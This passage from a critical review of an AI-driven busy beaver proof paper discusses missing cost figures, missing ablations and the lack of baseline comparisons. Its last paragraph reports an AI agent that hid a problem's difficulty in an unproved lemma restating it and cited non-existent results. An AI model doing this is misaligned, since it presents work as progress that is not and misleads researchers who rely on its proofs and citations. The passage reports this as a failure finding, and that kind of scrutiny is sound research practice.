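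The paper doesn't report any costs. With 1,163 machines, 100 patterns for each and one attempt per pattern, Gemini could have made up to 116,300 attempts in the first pass, each with up to five turns. The second pass allowed up to 20,800 more. These counts exclude the informal proofs, the Lean agent's runs of up to 72 hours and the whole follow-up run. Without prices or running times, nobody can estimate what a new rule system costs, even to within a factor of a thousand.

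Tsoukalas and colleagues, by comparison, put the cost of each solved Erdős problem at a few hundred dollars, which they note excludes the cost of finding problems within reach. Dos Santos and colleagues cite the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* for its emphasis on understanding. The declaration also asks authors to disclose the computing resources they used.

The paper has no ablations, which are runs with one part of a system removed to see how much that part contributes. Ablations matter because elaborate designs often turn out to be unnecessary. For example, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four versions of their agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. The simplest version, in which a language model repeatedly revises a proof using Lean's error messages, also solved all nine. It cost more on the hardest problems but less on many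 of the others.

Adamczewski then gave newer language models a few basic tools and the same 492 OEIS conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, against 44 for AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per success. More complicated agents did no better on a sample of 100. The models were a few months newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, it fits the busy beaver experiment, where a general-purpose agent with a newer model produced most of the proofs. One could test whether the four-stage pipeline was needed by giving that agent only the machines' codes and a Lean library, with none of the earlier code or results.

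The most important missing comparison is with ordinary programs. Dos Santos and colleagues don't report running the volunteers' software or Harland's program on their 52 candidates. The language model's contribution would look much smaller if any of these programs produced closed rule systems for most of the eleven machines. If they all failed, the case for the system would be considerably stronger than it is in the paper.

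There is also little information about the system's failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's best failed attempts and found that it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the problem. It also cited results from the literature that didn't exist. A similar study of the 26 unproved candidates could show whether the system had found false rules or true ones that it couldn't prove.
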